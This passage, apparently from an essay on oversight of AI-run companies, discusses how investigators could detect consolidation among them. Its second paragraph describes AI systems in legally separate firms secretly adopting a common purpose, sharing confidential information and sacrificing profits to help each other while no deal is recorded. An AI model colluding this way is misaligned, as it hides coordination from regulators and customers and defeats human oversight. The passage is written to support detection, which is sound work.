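Price alone would not be enough, because a buyer may pay a high price to shut a competitor down. Researchers would also need to know whether anyone used the target's system after the deal. If AI-run organizations often copied their rivals, many would close even though their services were still in demand, and the survivors would offer the same services having bought only hardware.

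A merger of goals could be harder to find, because two AI systems might start working for a common purpose while their companies stayed legally separate. No shares would change hands, and the companies might have no deal to report. Investigators could look for companies that stopped competing for customers, shared information that rivals normally keep secret, or gave up profits to help each other. But human companies that fix prices can look similar from the outside, so investigators would also need access to the AI systems and records of their communications.
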